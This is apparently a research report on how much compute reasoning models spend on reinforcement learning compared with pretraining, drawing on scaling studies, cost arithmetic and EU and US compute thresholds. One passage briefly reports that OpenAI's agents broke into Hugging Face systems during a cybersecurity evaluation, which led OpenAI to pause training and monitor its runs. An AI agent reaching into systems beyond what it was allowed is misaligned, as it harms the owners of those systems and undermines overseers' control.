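If the estimate is right, GPT-5 was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with a simplified example. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Reasoning training then made post-training effective enough that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

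| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | r in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | 1% |
| With reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | 10% |

The ratio r rises tenfold in this example although post-training costs the same in both rows. A high r at a frontier laboratory can therefore come from a smaller base model as well as a larger RL budget. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the tenfold saving is approximate and depends on the benchmark.

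OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs problems and environments that people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. The experiments probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop overall, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

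Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If all of them had been H100s running at 35% utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied the entire stock for more than two months.

Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is probably right, but it depends on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate also inferred from benchmarks. In the reconstruction above, GPT-5 passes that figure once r exceeds about 85%, well within the assumed range. If GPT-4.5's pretraining cost $200 million, it took about 10^26 FLOP at Epoch AI's conversion rate, and GPT-5 stays below that for almost any r up to 200%.

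### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and its explanations are the most detailed public account of how a frontier laboratory schedules reinforcement learning (RL). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

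OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, adds that the larger runs OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after introducing new security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. So reinforcement learning has become a large undertaking that OpenAI plans separately from the model's release. OpenAI does not give the run's FLOP, GPU-hours, cost or duration, and "largest planned" compares it only with OpenAI's other runs.

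OpenAI now monitors all RL training that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP at k = 8, so monitoring would add about 5% to a run's total FLOP. If the 20% refers to GPU time and generation takes 70–90% of the run's GPU time, the run would need 14–18% more GPU-hours.

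OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said the model came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast that OpenAI would return to larger runs after GPT-5. Converting the GPU count into FLOP requires knowing the chip type, the run's duration and how compute was divided between training stages. Three months on 100,000 H100s would give 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization, which is typical of pretraining, and 3.8 × 10^25 at 5%, the low end for RL. Newer chips would raise both figures.

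**No public estimate exists of total training compute or reinforcement learning compute for Astra or any other closed model released in 2026.** Epoch AI used to infer undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores, but it doesn't do so for reasoning models because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Its list therefore includes o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without compute estimates.

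OpenAI has been more open about pretraining. In late 2026, it published the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the value changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. SemiAnalysis says much the same about the 18 months in which, by its account, OpenAI kept using GPT-4o as a base.

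OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the period, which may affect the log-perplexity comparison, and the company admits that it tested on only a small amount of text. The measurements also reflect the quality of pretraining rather than its size, so they can't supply the denominator of r. However, log-perplexity has been improving again since GPT-5.3. If OpenAI achieved this partly with larger pretraining runs, its RL budget could have grown a great deal without raising r.

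Anthropic, Google and xAI have released even less about RL in 2026. None of them has disclosed the amount or share of compute it uses for RL. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, did not say how compute is divided between training stages for the model it is training with Cursor. SemiAnalysis credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from larger pretraining runs, so their ratios of RL to pretraining compute may well be lower than OpenAI's.

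Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a data company whose customers include Google DeepMind and Meta, said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL in February 2026, compared with "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). These figures describe one supplier's work, so they are only indirect evidence of how laboratories divide their compute. Pretraining mostly uses text that laboratories don't buy from such companies, so RL's share of compute could be far lower.

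Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX and a former Google engineer, argues in his lecture in Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope* that, because of RL, laboratories may train models on up to 100 times more text than would be optimal for pretraining alone. A smaller model trained for longer costs less to run, and reinforcement learning requires running it a lot. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the usual optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter is 2 trillion tokens, so 100 times more is 200 trillion. An r of 100% would then take 150 trillion rollout tokens at k = 8. Pope's argument gives a reason for laboratories to train this way but isn't evidence that any of them did.

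### When tenfold growth has to stop

In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that reasoning training couldn't keep growing as fast as it had from o1 to o3. A laboratory can increase RL tenfold every few months only while RL is a small part of its compute. If RL is 1% of the total, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%. If RL is half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. That is more than a year's growth in frontier training compute, which Epoch AI puts at about fourfold a year. Once RL reaches that scale, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

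The time this takes depends on the starting point:

years = log10(frontier compute / RL compute) / (3 − 0.6)

RL compute growing tenfold every four months gains 3 orders of magnitude a year, and frontier training compute growing fourfold a year gains 0.6. Epoch AI's R1 baseline puts o3's RL compute at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so RL would catch up with a frontier that starts at 10^26 FLOP in about six months, around October 2025. The corrected baseline puts o3 at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so catching up would take 13 to 14 months, until around June 2026. Epoch AI expected convergence within about a year if RL started less than three orders of magnitude below the frontier.

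xAI's claim for Grok 4 came only two months after the argument. If RL and pretraining took similar GPU-hours, one laboratory had already reached the point where another tenfold increase would multiply its total budget. Epoch AI repeated in September 2025 that the pace probably couldn't last much more than another year.

Astra's release allows a rough check on whether that pace lasted. It came sixteen months after o3's, enough time for four more tenfold increases. Starting from Epoch AI's baseline, RL compute would have reached 6 × 10^28 FLOP by then. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 20% utilization would need almost a century to perform that much computation, and even chips ten times as fast would need almost ten years. On this baseline, growth must therefore have slowed well before Astra. Starting from the corrected baseline, the figure is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the same H100 cluster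 a little over three years. Much faster chips and a larger cluster could shorten this to a few months, so a run of that size isn't strictly impossible, but it would be several times larger than any training run with a published compute estimate.

Growth in reinforcement learning compute has therefore very likely slowed, though no laboratory has published the figures over time that would prove it. Epoch AI also suggested that progress in reasoning models might slow as a result, but there is no clear sign of this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on its benchmark index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as before. However, those data mostly predate the expected slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining has also improved again since then, which could hide a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning.

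## What additional reinforcement learning buys

A developer can improve a reasoning model with more pretraining, more reinforcement learning (RL), or by letting the model write longer answers each time someone uses it. The ratio r keeps rising only while RL improves the model more per dollar than the other two. Several groups have measured how scores rise with RL compute, though mostly with far less compute than commercial models are trained with.

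### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the largest of these studies, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 math problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 other problems, with 16 attempts at each, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers:

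R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far, R_0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B and C_mid describe efficiency, or how fast a run approaches the ceiling, and don't affect the ceiling itself.

With B = 2, close to the value for the study's best method, a run achieves 10% of its possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times C_mid. Well past the midpoint, another tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing unless the developer also raises the ceiling.

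Some changes to the training did raise the ceiling, A. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer rollouts also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, mostly affected efficiency.

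The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a maximum score of 0.645, and the score leveled off near 0.65. Fitting a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the same data gave a maximum of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem.

R1-Zero's run took about as many GPU-hours as Khatri and colleagues' longest run, but on slower chips. If a GB200 performs up to 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, their run took between 4.5 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 5–20% utilization. The low end is more likely. In their smaller runs, 1,000 steps of 768 rollouts took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so utilization would have been only about 5% even if every rollout had used its full 14,000 tokens. Relative to the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP would give an r of 2.6%.

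### Shorter runs fit several curves

A ceiling is hard to detect in a short run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps and fitted both the S-curve and a log-linear curve to its scores. On a log-linear curve, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200.

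The researchers continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute. A run on math problems stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while a run on math and code flattened in line with the S-curve. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for math. Even if every response had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, the 350 steps would have taken only 0.17% of the model's pretraining compute at k = 8, so such a run provides little evidence about what happens at an r of 10%.

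*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covers a wider range of model sizes, with 63 trained models from the Qwen2.5 series, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its curve is a power law for the error rate L, the share of held-out math problems that the model gets wrong:

L = constant × C^(−s)

If the exponent s is 0.1, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate by about 21%. Larger models have a higher s, so they learn more from each FLOP. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* shows that s grows more slowly with model size beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute, because a smaller model can take more steps for the same number of FLOP. Llama 3 models followed the same form of curve, but the largest reached about 50% correct, compared with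 59% for the largest Qwen model.

These runs used at most about 10^20 FLOP, which is around 0.001% of pretraining compute for the largest model. The responses were also short. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* plots average lengths of roughly 700 to 1,400 tokens for the instruction-tuned models. R1-Zero's responses were several times longer for most of its training, so the fitted exponents may not carry over to models that reason at length.

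### How pretraining changes the return

All of these experiments started from finished base models, so they can't show how much a developer should have spent on pretraining. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* varied both stages. The researchers pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and summarized the results in one formula:

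score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × log10(C_RL / C_ref)

The pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts moves in games it hasn't seen. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref, which is 10^20 FLOP here. The function g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute and depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. The formula is log-linear because most of the runs were too short to show a ceiling.

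Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value as RL compute increased. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more points from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size affected this rate of improvement less than the number of pretraining tokens did.

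The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. This supports Erdil's argument that RL works better on a strong base. It also means a developer who doubles pretraining compute may have good reason to increase RL as well, which would leave r roughly unchanged.

### Splitting a fixed budget

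In the chess experiments, the best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget. For the model with 20 million parameters, it went from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. These are shares of the total, so they have to be converted to r:

r = share / (1 − share)

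Excluding fine-tuning, shares of 5%, 20%, 28% and 32% correspond to an r of 5%, 25%, 39% and 47%. Most open reasoning models have an r of a few percent or less when measured in FLOP, which could suggest that their developers used too little compute for RL.

That conclusion would be premature. The combined budgets in the chess experiments were about 20,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining budget. The pretraining data also consisted entirely of chess games, which prepare a model directly for chess puzzles, while a general base model learns a great deal that isn't needed for math problems. Finally, the shares are measured in FLOP. RL has lower hardware utilization than pretraining, so each FLOP costs more, and a developer trying to save money would choose a smaller RL share.

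The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the metric. More RL kept raising the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, RL barely improved the larger models, and additional pretraining was often the better use of compute.

A developer can also put part of the budget into a stage between pretraining and RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) tested this "mid-training" on models with 100 million parameters and synthetic arithmetic problems. Pretraining covered problems that take 2 to 10 operations. In mid-training, the models learned to predict worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, and RL used problems from the same range. The researchers compared mid-training alone, RL alone and three mixtures, counting each RL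 token as 10/6 of a mid-training token, which matches k = 10.

Mid-training with a little RL gave the best single-attempt scores on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which no stage had covered, mixtures with more RL did better, but combining mid-training with RL still beat RL alone by 10.8%. Cursor's experiment with continued pretraining is consistent with this.

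The table compares the largest RL runs in these studies with the estimate of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for R1-Zero.

| Study | Models | Largest RL run, FLOP | Compared with R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 0.45–1.8 × 10^23 | 3 to 14 times as large |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14 billion | up to 5 × 10^21 | less than half |
| *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | 0.5 to 72 billion | 10^20 | about 1/130 |
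| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | 20 to 680 million, chess | 10^20 | about 1/130 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | about 10^18 | about 1/10,000 |

Only one study reaches the size of a real open-model run, and its longest run was at least 50 times smaller than Grok 4's RL is estimated to have been. The only study that fits a formula for dividing compute between pretraining and RL is one of the smaller ones.

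### More reliable answers or new ones

RL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Cheng and colleagues found that on math tests, the trained model usually scored higher than the base model with one attempt per problem but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024 attempts at each. It also used fewer distinct strategies per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24.

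One exception was BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Training on math raised the model's single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are a small sample, though, so some of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

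Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their experiments, RL extended the range of problems a model could solve only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were slightly too hard for the model. RL also failed to carry a skill over to a new type of story problem when that type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded when it made up 1%.

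### Ord's argument

In a November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL gives a poor return on compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows the AIME score rising with RL compute, and the other with the compute used for each answer. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a factor of 100.

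Using 100 times as much compute per answer raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore adds about half as many points per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute.

OpenAI's later chart for o3 has a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. The rule also implies that a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about as much as making answers three times as long. Ord finds that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was similar on two other tests, which fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did.

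Much of the benefit of RL also depends on longer answers. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model he thinks it was built from. At equal answer length, the reasoning model is only slightly better. Most of its advantage comes from its ability to use answers about 30 times as long. These longer answers add to the company's costs every time someone uses the model, on top of the one-time cost of training.

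Ord combines his rule with older estimates of how compute per answer trades off against pretraining compute to make an "educated guess" that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gains from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. Like Epoch AI, he expects that RL compute can grow cheaply only until it reaches the size of pretraining compute.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replies to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that longer answers often seem more efficient than more RL for tasks a model can already solve, and that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs. But it considers the figure of 10,000 unreliable, because Ord had to read slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis.

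The slope of performance against RL compute can also change. Epoch AI cites Khatri and colleagues, whose best method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the compute budget, so later models may well improve more per FLOP.

Longer answers cost more, but Epoch AI argues that the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to about five a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that prices generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but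 warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

Falling prices weaken Ord's point about the lasting cost of longer answers, but they do much less to weaken his point about the rising cost of training. Better methods could make more RL worth that cost, but Khatri and colleagues' results show that performance can improve faster with added compute and still plateau.

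### When more reinforcement learning pays

Ord's rule can be turned into a rough test of how high r should go. Suppose that ten times as much RL gives the same improvement as answers three times as long. Let P be the cost of pretraining and I the cost of running the model over its lifetime. The extra RL costs 9 × r × P, while the longer answers cost an extra 2 × I. RL is the cheaper option as long as

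r < (2/9) × I / P

Here r is measured in money, before the increase. If a developer spends as much on running the model as on pretraining it, a tenfold increase in RL pays for itself as long as r is below 22%. If running the model costs five times as much as pretraining, the limit is 110%.

A company that serves a model to many customers may therefore have good reason to push r, the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, above 1, as Cursor reports doing with Composer 1.5. A developer that only publishes weights has less financial reason to do so, because it doesn't pay for other people's use of the model. The test depends on Ord's rule, which is uncertain, and the limit would be lower if answers were cheaper.

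### Tasks, time and stability

A long run needs a large supply of suitable problems. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, so their training set shrank as the run went on.

Developers can reuse problems. In one experiment, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the model began to overfit.

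A high r requires many different problems. For a base like DeepSeek-V3, an r of 10% in FLOP takes about 1.1 trillion rollout tokens. If the run used each problem 25 times, with 16 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each time, it would need about 280,000 different problems, compared with the 88,000 reasoning questions that DeepSeek listed for R1. An r of 100% would take 2.8 million. The run would need fewer problems if rollouts were longer, and more if some problems became too easy during training.

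Long rollouts also limit how quickly a run can finish. At 50 tokens per second, a 200,000-token rollout takes 67 minutes. If every update has to wait for such a rollout, 1,000 updates take 46 days, no matter how many chips the developer has.

Overlapping generation with training, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3, considerably shortens the time needed. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by letting training run up to eight updates ahead of generation. With the same allowance, the 1,000 updates could take as little as six days. A developer can also generate more rollouts for each update, so the time limit restricts the number of updates more than total compute.

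More compute helps only if training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues' starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit. Several other methods leveled off early or got worse with further training. Some runs with small batches kept improving on problems like those in training but stopped improving on other tests. The method that looks best in a short trial can therefore be the wrong choice for a long run, so a developer may need to run several fairly long trials before committing to a high r.

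## How far open reasoning models are from the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

Legal thresholds apply to a model's total training compute, so how close a reasoning model comes to them depends mostly on how much pretraining its base received. DeepSeek-R1 is at about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and all the post-training behind it accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of that. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 are exceptions that probably exceed 10^25 FLOP because of the training Cursor added to an open base.

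### What counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 27, 2026) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore belongs in this class, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

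Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation rules unless the model has systemic risk.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing the threshold. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems but not those for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 20, 2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, including R1, QwQ-32B and the first Qwen3 models.

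The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in an annex how to count cumulative compute, which Article 51 doesn't. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As a general rule, they say providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

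| Compute | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes |
| Training of existing weights that the developer started from | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and value functions | No |
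| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |

The annex doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they are text that a model generates for its own training, so they fit the description of private synthetic data. On that reading, a developer counts the compute for generating rollouts, including any it discards, as well as the compute for training on them.

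For some runs, the legal count is smaller than the compute used. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers could leave out the training of its second network, because that network is a value function. R1-Zero arguably counts as a teacher of R1, because it supplied examples for R1's cold start. If so, DeepSeek could leave out R1-Zero's training, but R1's total would still round to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Estimating the total for a regulator

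Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

The annex's examples of the hardware method assume 50% utilization, which is far too high for most reinforcement learning. At 50% utilization, the 142,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek listed for training R1-Zero and R1 would come to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times the estimate from the rollouts. A developer using the hardware method would need to measure utilization separately for each training stage.

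For large dense language models, the architecture method uses the rule C ≈ 6ND, which leaves out attention. The guidelines count a model as large if it has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. This seems to be a mistake, since Kaplan and colleagues' condition used the model's internal width, not its parameter count. At a context of 65,536 tokens, a model with only 100,000 parameters would easily meet the guidelines' condition, so the condition can't be used to tell when attention matters.

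For a dense model with 32 billion parameters, attention adds about a third to the compute for rollouts of 32,000 tokens. That alone would exceed the 30% margin if reinforcement learning made up most of the total compute, but it makes little difference when reinforcement learning is 1%.

Providers have to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the first estimate is below 10^25, they should keep tracking compute for as long as they develop the model. A developer that keeps training a model after release, as Cursor does, could therefore cross the threshold months later.

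The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. This is in some tension with recital 111, which describes cumulative compute as covering activities that improve the model "prior to deployment".

### Modifying another developer's model

Most of the open reasoning models covered earlier started from another company's weights. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

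Community reasoning models are far below this limit. Prime Intellect's post-training for INTELLECT-3 took about 3.5% of the compute used to pretrain its base. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, NVIDIA's recovery training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 1%. NVIDIA started from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is well above the EU threshold, but NVIDIA would have had to add more than 10^25 FLOP to become a provider under this test.

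If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies:

| Original model | Limit for the modification |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The second figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. That is very low for a large base model. INTELLECT-3's post-training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of what the one-third rule allows. If Z.ai hadn't published the number of pretraining tokens and Prime Intellect couldn't have estimated it, the fixed limit would have applied, and the same work would have exceeded it and made Prime Intellect a provider.

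Providers that modify a model need to document only their own changes and training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have it too, and its provider must meet all the duties for such models.

For models without systemic risk, the guidelines also use a narrower definition of training compute, which covers only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. It isn't clear whether this includes generating rollouts. If it doesn't, then for a reinforcement learning run that uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token, only 6 would count under the one-third rule, but all 8 would count toward the 10^25 threshold.

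The two tests leave a small gap for bases trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Another company could push the total over 10^25 by adding less than a third of the base's training compute, and it wouldn't become the provider under the indicative test. None of the open bases examined here falls in that range by pretraining compute, though Qwen3-32B comes close at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The 10^26 laws in the United States

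California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification by the developer. The statute doesn't specify whether compute used to generate rollouts or synthetic data counts.

It also isn't entirely clear whether a company that downloads a base model must count another company's pretraining, though the mention of the original training run suggests that it must. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 is a "frontier developer" with basic transparency duties. Stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

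New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 both use the same 10^26 compute threshold as California's law. Amendments in 2026 also brought the RAISE Act's definitions and revenue test close to California's.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, had earlier required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

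A revenue test would exempt many small groups that publish open reasoning models, even if their models crossed 10^26 FLOP. It wouldn't exempt Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million.

### How much post-training would reach each threshold

For a base with pretraining compute C_pre, the post-training ratio needed to reach a threshold T is:

r* = T / C_pre − 1

An r* of 2 means that post-training would need twice as much compute as pretraining. The table compares r* with the observed ratios, which are also ratios of FLOP written as decimals, so 0.01 means 1%.

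| Base model | Pretraining FLOP | r* for 10^25 | r* for 10^26 | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.9 | 58 | 0.035 (INTELLECT-3) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 | 29 | 0.006 (R1 with R1-Zero); at least 0.014–0.1 (V3.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 | 28 | 0.003 (DeepSeek's run); 0.0003–0.03 (QwQ-32B) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 | 20 | 0.00003–0.014 |
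| MiniMax-M1's base | 5.2 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.009–0.035 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 0.7 | 16 | 3 and 5.7 (Composer 2 and 2.5, claimed) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.9 × 10^24 | 0.4 | 13 | 0.00003–0.011 |

Apart from Composer, none of these models comes close to the ratio it would need. To take V3 past 10^25, DeepSeek would have needed about 335 times the post-training compute it used for R1-Zero and R1. Even if V3.2's "10%" refers to FLOP, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 20 times that budget. The Qwen3 ranges cover only the reasoning RL stage, but the other post-training stages would have to be many times larger to change the result.

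The distance looks very different depending on whether we compare post-training alone or the cumulative total with the threshold:

| Model | Post-training FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Cumulative FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 2 × 10^22 | 0.2% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | at least 0.5–3.3 × 10^23 | 0.5–3.3% | 3.6–3.8 × 10^24 | 36–38% |
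| MiniMax-M1 | 0.5–1.8 × 10^23 | 0.5–1.8% | 5.3–5.4 × 10^24 | 53–54% |
| Qwen3-32B | up to 8 × 10^22 | up to 0.8% | 7.0 × 10^24 | 70% |

The V3.2 total includes continued pretraining, and both V3.2 percentages are minimums. Post-training compute for these models is 30 to 500 times below 10^25 FLOP. The legal thresholds apply to total compute, which is only 1.4 to 6 times below 10^25 FLOP. The highest total in the table is 7% of 10^26 FLOP.

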